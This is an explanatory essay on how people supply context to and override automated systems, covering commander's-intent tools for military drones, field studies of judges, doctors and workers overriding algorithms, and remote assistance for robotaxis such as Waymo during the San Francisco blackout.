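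The final number doesn't include the reasons behind it. In Miller's illustration, any request that no specific rule covers gets a value of 0.1. An urgent message about passengers fleeing the road could wait behind routine messages if nobody had thought to write a rule for it. Miller described both systems as proofs of concept that had not yet been rigorously tested with human operators.

### RECITAL and Onto4MAT

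In the military, a commander's intent, the rules of engagement and the authority to act often reach people separately. *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems* (McDermott and Folds, 2022) proposes a language called RECITAL to combine them. The commander enters the mission's purpose, key actions and end state, along with the rules of engagement and who may decide what. The software attaches this information to each stage of the mission and presents it at six levels of detail, from a ten-second summary to complete technical logs. It should also alert the operator when new information affects the mission.

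McDermott and Folds illustrate the need for this with an invented mine-clearing mission in the Strait of Hormuz. A drone finds a suspected mine near a zone it must not enter for political reasons. Neither its maps nor the operator's are detailed enough to show which side of the boundary the mine is on, so the operator lets the drone destroy it. The mine was inside the zone, as better satellite data would have shown, and destroying it causes an international incident. Human approval does not help because the operator lacks the same fact as the drone. With RECITAL, the software would alert the operator to check the location, and the drone would hand back control for that part of the mission.

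The same scenario contains a conflict between the task and the rules. Drones may not carry out reconnaissance below 10,000 feet within 10 nautical miles of the Iranian coast. One ship's drone can detect mines only from 2,000 feet or lower, and a corner of the search area is about 9.5 nautical miles from an island. Software given all these facts could determine that the drone may not search that corner, but not whether the commander would rather leave mines there or ask for an exception.

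McDermott and Folds demonstrated the display in a simple simulation. In 2022, they considered it impractical for software to take in a commander's intent as free text, because the language processing needed was far beyond what was available. Language models have since made language processing much less of an obstacle.

Onto4MAT is an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them that software can reason with. Hepworth and colleagues suggest using it to turn a commander's intent into entries for roles, effects, constraints and justifications, which people and machines could both read and update. In the valley, the entries might include the facts that passengers board at bridge 2, that the evacuation needs passengers, and that low-flying drones frighten people. The drone could then infer that a low flight over bridge 2 threatens the evacuation. Without the entry linking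 drones to fear, it could not infer this from the ontology alone.

Checking that the machine has understood the intent is harder than entering it. Hepworth and colleagues observe that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, usually by asking people questions about the machine. They add that researchers have not agreed on a definition of the machine's understanding.

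### The US Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran the DASH experiments, in which companies built AI tools for battle management and operators tried them. The second experiment, in July, tested tools for choosing a weapon for each target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools gave recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with about the same accuracy. In one case, only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, but one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 per cent.

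In the third experiment, in September, people and AI tools produced complete courses of action, such as a plan for an airstrike or for protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid. The organizers monitored the output for hallucinations and found none.

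The Air Force judged the plans itself and compared typical human performance with the best of several tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately put the participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that devising courses of action was only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out.

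People and software both received about 20 pages of briefing papers, including the commander's intent and data on weapons. People often forgot or misremembered details under pressure, while the best tools retained everything. But the company behind the best tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated all the narrative text for its software, so people may have done part of the work of encoding the intent.

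The experiment shows that software can plan quickly from a purpose stated at the start. It gives much weaker evidence of what software does when the purpose changes halfway through, as in the drone's original flight, or when the plan fails, as in Shattuck and Woods's experiment. The 97 per cent and 34 per cent figures come from different tasks and measure different things, so they can't show that the software understood intent better than the company commanders did.

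Reviewing plans can be easier than reviewing a classifier's labels, because a commander who rejects a good plan can usually pick another. Suppose 30 per cent of a tool's plans are unworkable, and a reviewer rejects 60 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the good ones, as in the earlier example of vehicle labels. A plan chosen at random from the plans that remain then has a 15 per cent chance of being unworkable. If only 3 per cent of the tool's plans were unworkable, the chance would be 1.3 per cent.

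These gains depend on reviewers having enough time. In the July experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, which would leave a reviewer 0.6 seconds per solution. The gains also depend on reviewers recognizing the errors. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that subtle mistakes take more expertise to correct than absurd ones.

### Whether a model of the intent is enough

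Writers on military AI disagree about who should apply a commander's purpose once the plan stops working. Hepworth and colleagues would let the machine do much of this. They concede that a machine cannot understand a mission as a person does, but argue that it can hold a functional model of the objectives, constraints and commander's intent, and act within it. In a 2020 assessment, Robert Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether commander's intent could apply to machines, and Hepworth and colleagues change that answer to "yes".

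A fictional driverless vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital illustrates the idea. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, and the delay stays within the limit. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, finds that it hasn't got through, and takes the detour without waiting. The commander approves the detour when the message arrives.

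This example clearly describes what Hepworth and colleagues want machines to do, but it is invented, so it isn't evidence that machines can do it. The choice is also fairly easy, because the soldier's condition is stable and the detour keeps the vehicle hidden. If the soldier were dying and the only faster road were exposed to enemy fire, the vehicle would have to weigh one life against the risk of an attack, and the commander's instructions might not determine which route it should take.

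Hepworth and colleagues point out that a vehicle that needs constant human control is vulnerable when an enemy jams its radio. A vehicle that can exceed its limits when it loses contact avoids that weakness but lets the enemy increase the machine's freedom by jamming it. Commanders would need to state separately which limits the machine may relax and which it must always obey.

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano argue that human approval of a strike often comes too late, because software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving the person a narrow choice. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a similar problem, since they made the final decision with little evidence beyond the computer's conclusions. But if people had to approve every earlier step as well, the software would lose its speed.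 Annett and Giordano would therefore build commanders' preferences into it from the start.

Their proposal separates a machine's behaviour into parts that change slowly, such as its pursuit of the commander's objectives, and parts that change quickly, such as its reactions to local events. A weighting function preserves the slow parts and strengthens or weakens the fast ones according to the mission's priorities and acceptable risk. The article reports no test of the method. It also treats the commander's intent as slow to change, but headquarters changed the purpose of the original drone's flight in a single message. Someone would have to update the weights immediately after such a change.

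Other writers are more doubtful that a machine can apply the intent. According to Hepworth and colleagues, Bunker worried that battlefield uncertainty would make the context unclear to machines, and found no agreement that shared understanding could extend from technical questions to moral ones. An official quoted by Breaking Defense said people would have to check AI plans and make the decision "for the foreseeable future". Lange and colleagues also warned that an operator may misread an unfamiliar but correct manoeuvre and interrupt it. In their simulation of vehicles guarding an area, tactics the software had learned coped better than fixed ones when threats came from only two sides instead of all four, but people found the learned tactics hard to interpret.

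Under all of these proposals, people still choose the purpose. The case for letting machines apply it is strongest where contact is unreliable, delay is harmful and the commander has ranked the likely conflicts in advance. It is weakest where two parts of the intent conflict in a way nobody foresaw, because the machine would then be making the commander's choice.

Testing can only partly establish whether a system will act within a commander's intent. In June 2026 the US military launched Agent Network, a system in which AI agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* and concluded that such agents weaken the assumptions behind those practices. For example, an agent that remembers earlier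 work may behave differently a week after its test, even if nobody has changed its software. Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims. "The drone stays above 1,000 metres near people" is narrow enough, but "the drone acts within the commander's intent" is far too broad.

### Policy on human judgment

US policy on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A commander can therefore exercise judgment by deciding where, when and for what purpose to use such a weapon.

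The word "appropriate" allows both approval of individual strikes and broader delegation. Annett and Giordano complain that the directive establishes the need for human involvement but offers no doctrine for implementing it. International negotiators have also moved towards flexible wording. Hepworth and colleagues report that the United Nations group of government experts on these weapons has replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

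An operator can be present without exercising judgment. Richard and colleagues warn that AI agents can shorten the time operators have to intervene and make it harder for them to understand what the system is doing. An operator who has ten seconds to approve a strike, without knowing why the software chose the target, may satisfy a rule about human involvement but contribute little knowledge of the commander's purpose.

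## What field studies of overrides found

Meehl wanted to judge clinicians' exceptions by counting how often they were right. This is hard for drone supervisors, who override the machine in varied situations and often never learn what would have happened otherwise. Courts, shops, banks and social services keep better records. Their staff make thousands of similar decisions after seeing a computer's recommendation, and the organization later learns whether a defendant came to court or customers bought the stock. Researchers can use these outcomes to test whether people add information or only noise when they depart from a recommendation.

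These settings are in some ways easier than supervising a vehicle or a weapon. A judge or loan officer usually has at least a few minutes, and the case doesn't change while they decide. Most of the algorithms use a short list of recorded facts, so a person can easily know something relevant that isn't on the list. The goal is also fairly settled. Bail judges in one of the studies could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit another offence, whereas the drone's supervisor may have to work out what headquarters wants. The studies are therefore good evidence on whether people have useful private information and can tell it from irrelevant detail, but poor evidence on whether an operator can act on it in time.

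### Detecting information the algorithm lacks

Suppose two patients are identical on every fact an algorithm uses. A doctor admits one to hospital and sends the other home, and only the first turns out to have needed admission. The doctor may have noticed something the algorithm couldn't, or may have been lucky. Over many such pairs, luck alone should produce about as many wrong choices as right ones.

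Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They pair cases with matching inputs, then copy the data, giving each pair a 50 per cent chance of having its two decisions swapped. They repeat this many times and count the errors in each copy. If the decisions contain no information beyond the algorithm's inputs, the copies should have about as many errors as the original. If the original has fewer errors than nearly all the copies, the person was using something that no algorithm restricted to those inputs could reproduce.

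A person can pass this test and still be less accurate than the algorithm. Suppose 100 roads look the same to a drone's software, and ten of them are blocked. The software classifies them all as clear and is right about 90. A supervisor who has been listening to local radio calls 30 of them blocked, including eight of the ten that are. The supervisor is right about those eight and 68 of the clear roads, or 76 in all, so letting the supervisor overrule the software would lower accuracy by 14 percentage points. But 27 per cent of the roads the supervisor called blocked are blocked, compared with 3 per cent of the rest, a difference the software can't detect. Sending the drone to check the 30 suspect roads would find eight of the ten blockages, while checking 30 roads at random would find only about three.

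Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern among emergency doctors. They studied 3,617 patients who came to three US hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure into a number from 0 to 23. The researchers counted patients as needing hospital care if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

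| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed care | Sent home, of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors made fewer correct decisions than either rule, partly because they took great care not to send a seriously ill patient home. But they also knew things the score left out. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the two decisions would have changed the number of errors in 44. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the doctor had admitted the patient who needed care and discharged the one who didn't. Without extra information, a result like this would be as unlikely as getting at least 42 heads in 44 coin tosses, or about 1 in 18 billion.

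Admission itself could explain part of this pattern, since a patient has to be in hospital to get an urgent procedure. Alur and colleagues think the data largely avoid this problem, because a different specialist usually decides on the procedure and the records include patients who returned after discharge. Some of what the doctors knew could also be added to the software. For example, the score doesn't include blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely.

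### When the decision changes the outcome

The test is harder to interpret when people act in order to change the outcome, as they usually do when they override a machine. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Discretion in the Loop*, a study of college advisers at Georgia State University. An earlier trial had randomly assigned 1,037 new students to either ordinary advising or a more intensive programme, in which specially trained advisers used software that flagged students at risk. Students in the programme got better grades and were more likely to graduate. Schechtman and colleagues wanted to know what the advisers' own judgement had contributed.

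Five advisers logged 5,269 meetings with the programme's 520 students, choosing from a list of 20 interventions such as correcting a schedule or suggesting career counselling. Schechtman and colleagues found that five of the 20 interventions were linked to students' later grades or continued enrolment, even among students with similar university records. From this, they estimated that advisers plausibly used context the algorithm lacked to target about two in three of the interventions they made.

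"Plausibly" matters here because passing the test is necessary but not sufficient to show expertise. If advisers learn something in conversation and use it to choose the students who will benefit most, their choices should be linked to outcomes among students with identical records, unless the help happens to exactly cancel a difference between the students. But the same link can appear without any expertise. Suppose advisers choose students for tutoring at random, and tutoring raises everyone's chance of passing from 60 to 80 per cent. The tutored students will do better than others with the same records, although the advisers knew nothing special about them. Advisers could also correctly identify struggling students and give them useless help, which would then be linked to worse outcomes.

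Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone can't establish expert targeting. An experiment could come closer by comparing students whom advisers chose for help with students who got the same help at random. The advisers' written comments show that they considered money problems, career plans and personal circumstances. The researchers did not have the risk predictions from the time, so they could not check how often advisers had departed from those predictions.

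### When overrides made decisions worse

Bail judges decide whether a defendant stays in jail before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

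A judge may override the algorithm because he or she is more lenient than it is, rather than because of a different view of who is risky. To separate the two reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, the researchers compared those releases with releasing the 80 per cent who had the lowest risk scores. The better choices would produce a lower rate of misconduct among the people released.

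Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, so their misconduct rate has to be estimated. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants, but some judges released a larger share than others. Angelova and colleagues plotted defendants' misconduct rate under each judge against the judge's release rate, then extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone had been released. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have done.

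At the judges' existing release rates, their choices raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm's choices. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 per cent did better. An estimated 69 per cent, with a wide margin of error, did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The defendants the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9 per cent, higher than the estimated 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everyone.

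The judges may have had goals other than preventing misconduct, but the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues gave more weight to serious offences or looked separately at defendants of different races and ages. Luck doesn't explain the differences between judges very well either, because a judge who did one percentage point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

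The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and used its inputs in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues looked for a difference in private information by training a model to predict each group's decisions from those inputs alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their behaviour, so they were apparently making good use of other information. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs and would have made better decisions by following their usual patterns consistently.

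Some of the weaker judges' mistakes came from being less willing to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a particularly good predictor of misconduct. They also overreacted to hearings in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Over the four shifts after such a hearing, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. A drone supervisor who has just seen one dangerous error may similarly start rejecting good recommendations from an unrelated part of the system.

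*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 27 bankers at a German savings bank each assessed ten personal loans, before and after seeing an AI system's estimate of the risk. The researchers paid them for correct recommendations on whether to invest. The bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI did, so they had no private information about the borrower. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's 30 per cent of the time, but were not significantly more or less accurate than the AI's. With so few bankers, their true accuracy could have been anywhere from about 8 percentage points below the AI's to about 2 above it.

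The bank's customers nevertheless preferred advice that a banker had approved. The researchers gave 130 customers recommendations on ten loans and told them that the advice came from an AI, a banker working with an AI, or a banker. On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave identical advice, customers followed it 79 per cent of the time when they knew a banker had worked with the AI, and 68 per cent when they thought it came from the AI alone. A further experiment suggested that the banker's involvement increased customers' emotional trust, but not their belief that the advice was accurate. The banker's involvement made customers more money because the advice was fairly good, but it would have made them lose more if the advice had been bad.

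### When people and algorithms did better together

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell from their study of child welfare workers whether overrides were better for the children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a later randomized trial, used hospital records to measure what happened to the children involved. In a US county, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to choose which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could consult an algorithm that rated the child's risk of entering foster care from 1 to 20. The trial had a sample of 4,681.

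Children in the group with the algorithm had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of reports in both groups. The teams did not simply send investigators to the children with the highest scores. Judging by their meeting notes, the algorithm drew their attention to things it didn't measure, such as who lived in the home and what had changed since the last report. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams from searching through a family's history and left them more time to consider the current allegation.

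The algorithm predicted which children were at high risk, but the teams needed to know where an investigation would do the most good. A family that social workers already visit every week might have a high score and gain little from another visit. A person can therefore be right to override an accurate prediction if it doesn't measure the benefit of acting.

The 21 per cent figure compares people who had the algorithm with people who did not, so it measures the value of the algorithm more directly than the value of human discretion. For legal and practical reasons, the algorithm did not decide alone for any group of families. Grimon and Mills estimated statistically that people with the algorithm would have done better than the algorithm alone, but this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

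In a field experiment, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, compared decisions on loan applications made by people, by an algorithm and by the two together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicants, and either saw or did not see the reasons for the algorithm's recommendation. The joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said the improvement came from a fairly small number of cases and that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

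Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often they disagreed with it, but their disagreements were more often right. They did best when they noticed that the algorithm contradicted itself. For example, it might highlight an applicant's steady income and low debts and still recommend rejection. Evaluators could use this inconsistency as a warning sign without new facts about the applicant. According to Lu, the joint decisions led to fewer wrong rejections without significantly more risky approvals.

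### Limiting the number of overrides

If a few well-chosen overrides help and many do harm, an organization could limit their number. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* with 553 workers at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 vending machines. An algorithm decided how much of each product to put in a machine. The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of three groups. The first could not change the algorithm's quantities, the second could change them freely, and the third could lower the quantities of at most two products per machine.

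Compared with no overrides, unrestricted overrides reduced inventory by 1.95 per cent but cut sales by 1.19 per cent, because workers had removed some products that customers would have bought. With the limit, inventory fell by 1.28 per cent, about two-thirds as much, and sales did not fall.

Part of this could be due to workers making fewer overrides, good and bad. But if the limit had removed overrides at random, some of the damage to sales should have remained. Zhao and colleagues estimated the effect of the overrides made under each policy and found that workers with a limit chose better products to override, so the limit in effect gave them a stricter threshold for overriding.

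A fixed limit suits vending machines because the company loses little if a worker runs out of overrides and one machine holds too many bottles of tea. The limit works best when the algorithm's errors are scattered. If dust on a drone's lens caused it to mislabel ten trucks in a row, a supervisor with two overrides could correct only two of the labels. For a vehicle or a weapon, it would be safer to ask operators for a short reason after the second override, or to have a colleague review any further overrides later, while always letting operators stop the machine. Zhao and colleagues did not test either alternative.

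The best limit may also vary between workers. In a simulation, a policy that adapted the rules to each case increased the probability of a sale by a further 9.1 per cent, but the company has not tried it in the field. The bail results suggest a similar approach, because a ban on overriding the algorithm would also stop the 10 per cent of judges who improve on it. A court would first have to identify those judges, and Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise for that.

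### Which explanations researchers tested

Private information is the most obvious difference between helpful and harmful overrides, and some researchers have varied it in experiments. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that professional radiologists performed no better on average when given AI predictions, but did improve when given contextual information. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a field experiment at an Asian microloan company in which evaluators made better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. For the bail judges, however, Angelova and colleagues inferred the role of private information from the pattern of decisions, and they call that evidence suggestive.

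*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. Officers added more to profits when they collected and used "soft" information, such as an impression of the owner, that is hard to put into a database. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. These findings come from the company's loan records, not an experiment, so other differences between officers or loans might explain them.

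Evidence on experience is mixed. Experienced vending workers benefited most from the limit on overrides, but a judge's years of experience were not significantly related to performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the better group. Experience was not randomly assigned, so these comparisons can't show whether experience itself improves overrides.

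Incentives can change how often people override a machine without making their overrides any better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their previous behaviour. In a natural experiment studied by Albright, recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent, apparently because judges expected less blame for a bad outcome if they had followed the recommendation. An operator who expects blame only for overriding a machine may likewise accept its output despite good reason to doubt it.

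Feedback might explain why experience helps in some jobs and not in others. A worker who refills a vending machine can see on the next visit which products sold, but a judge who detains someone never finds out whether that person would have come to court. Workplace Insight's *Even when machines make better decisions than humans, people still override them* describes research on how people who learn whether the machine was right only when they take follow-up action may never discover that many of their overrides were mistakes. Limited feedback is a plausible explanation for the weaker judges' performance, but neither the bail study nor the vending experiment varied the feedback people received.

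An organization could create some of the missing feedback by ignoring a small random sample of overrides and seeing what happens. A vending company could do this at little risk, since the worst result is a few unsold drinks. Doing the same with an armed drone would mean carrying out strikes that an operator had tried to stop. The military would have to use simulations or recorded missions instead, and these can test an operator only on context that somebody thought to include.

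## Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies employ people whose main job is to supply context. The car drives itself, but when it encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a request to a person in an office who may be thousands of miles away. That person gives the car information or advice, which the industry calls remote assistance. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle over a radio link.

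Much of the public information about remote assistance comes from letters that seven companies wrote to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compared the assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo, whose robotaxis were then giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week, rejected a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers. A dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, but Waymo's assistants deal with a single request and move on.

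### One request from start to finish

Waymo's software sends a request when more context might help, even if the car could proceed confidently without it. A matching system sends the request to an available assistant who has passed a test for that type of task. Some tasks are simple, such as checking whether a car is clean or answering a yes-or-no question about the scene. Others are harder, such as suggesting a path around an obstacle.

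The assistant's view comes mostly from the car. At Zoox, a robotaxi company, assistants can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see what the software plans to do next. Motional's assistants see what the outside cameras and sensors capture, but not the cabin. Assistants can interpret a scene differently from the software, but they can't easily detect a fault in the cameras.

While the assistant looks at the scene, the software keeps controlling the car and working on its own answer. In 2024 Waymo compared this to "phone-a-friend", as quoted in NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines*. According to Waymo's letter, advice arrives within seconds on average, and the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers.

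The software can use or reject the advice it receives. In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant suggested a path, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to cross it. The assistant supplies context but cannot override the action the software has chosen. This reverses the roles in the off-switch game, where the robot proposes an action and the person decides whether to allow it.

Remote assistance relies on the software to recognize when it needs help. Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars between requests, so they can't grow complacent as Uber's test operator could in 2018. But they also can't catch a mistake if the car never sends a request.

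### Companies whose staff can move the car

Tesla gives its remote staff more power. They can change a car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, and reboot its systems. As a last resort, they can drive the car.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | The software may reject advice |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another, or direct it to stop | The software carries out every manoeuvre |
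| Tesla | All of the above, and drive the car if nothing else works | Takeover at 2 mph or less, top speed 10 mph, and the software must grant access |

Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in a lane on a fast road, a specially trained assistant in the US can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

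Tesla allows remote driving because an operator can free a stuck car without waiting for someone to reach it. However, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels about 4 feet in that time at 10 mph, and 29 feet at 65 mph. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the US and 250 for those abroad. Delay matters much less for advice, because the software checks a suggested path against what its sensors detect at the moment it acts.

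### How many assistants there are

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Roughly half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. The rest are in Arizona and Michigan, including everyone on the team that handles collisions and talks to the police. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB found that an assistant in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

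The fleet has since grown. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 4,488 driverless vehicles in November. Seventy assistants would then have 64 vehicles each, though Waymo may well have hired more assistants since February.

These ratios don't show how often the cars need people. If each answer took 30 seconds and all 70 assistants worked without a pause, they could answer about 1.4 million requests a week. Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, so they could have received at most one answer every 2.8 miles. The true rate could be anywhere below that. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their assistants intervene.

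Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022. By 2026, after its engineers had improved lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres, the share was about 6 per cent. Motional gave only the shares, but if the number of other requests had stayed the same, requests about obstacles would have fallen by more than 99 per cent. Motional also turns paths that people have reviewed into training data, so each review can reduce the need for later help.

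### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant that the car could go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came so close together that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

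Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. For a single car at a dark junction, asking for confirmation takes a few seconds and may prevent a crash.

The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, described the consequences after a public hearing in March 2026. It reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. That number equals half of Waymo's national fleet two months later, so it may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

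Waymo apologized at the hearing and said the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. Its representatives would not disclose the ratio of assistants to cars or how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic.

Soon after the blackout, Smith considered several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The wireless network might have failed, or the software might have rejected everything the assistants suggested. Smith also suspected poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo's account supports overload as an explanation, but doesn't describe how the company ordered the queue.

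Smith also argued that a car's level of automation depends on what it does while it waits. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stopping place, it fits level 4. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the better label, because it still depends on a person to get it out of trouble.

### When every car needs help at once

If 70 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, they can handle 140 requests a minute. If 200 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. The number of assistants comes from Waymo, but the time per request and the arrival rate are assumptions.

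| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 2.1 minutes |
| 10 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |
| 15 | 900 | 6.4 minutes |

The backlog can't keep growing at this rate, because a car that has stopped to wait sends no new requests. Suppose the blackout affects 1,000 cars, and each moving car needs an answer every five minutes on average. When all of them are moving, they send 200 requests a minute. The queue levels off with about 700 cars moving and 300 stopped, and each stop lasts about two minutes.

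Gridlock makes the delay much worse, because each request takes longer to resolve. If an assistant needs two minutes to find a way around other stopped cars, the 70 assistants together can handle only 35 requests a minute. Eventually only 175 of the 1,000 cars would be moving at any moment, and each stop would last about 24 minutes. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. It then helps to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. Remote driving might have moved some of the cars, but it would also have taken up more of each assistant's time.

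A company could have planned carefully for ordinary days and still been short of staff. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends a request every 30 minutes on average, independently of the others. The average is then 100 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of √100, or 10. A capacity of 140 requests a minute is four standard deviations above the average, so the assistants would very rarely fall behind. With four times as many cars, the average would be 400 and the standard deviation 20, so a capacity of 480 would give the same margin with half the spare capacity per car.

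The ordinary-day model assumes that requests are independent, but in a blackout one event causes many cars to send requests at once. Under that model, 200 requests in a minute is ten standard deviations above the average and practically impossible. Waymo says it tracks requests by city and time of day, along with projected trips and mileage, to ensure adequate staffing. Such a forecast leaves out a city-wide blackout unless planners add one.

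Hiring enough assistants for the busiest day would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can call in more, transfer requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Aurora says that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck will carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

Waymo's main change was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. During the blackout, assistants repeatedly supplied much the same context. Entering it once for the whole fleet removes most of the queue of requests, as entering the new mission into the software would for the six drones. It doesn't help with the next unanticipated event, such as a flood or a mobile network failure.

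### Wrong answers about a school bus

An assistant can also answer promptly but incorrectly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a school bus that had stopped to pick up students in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

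An assistant in Michigan answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

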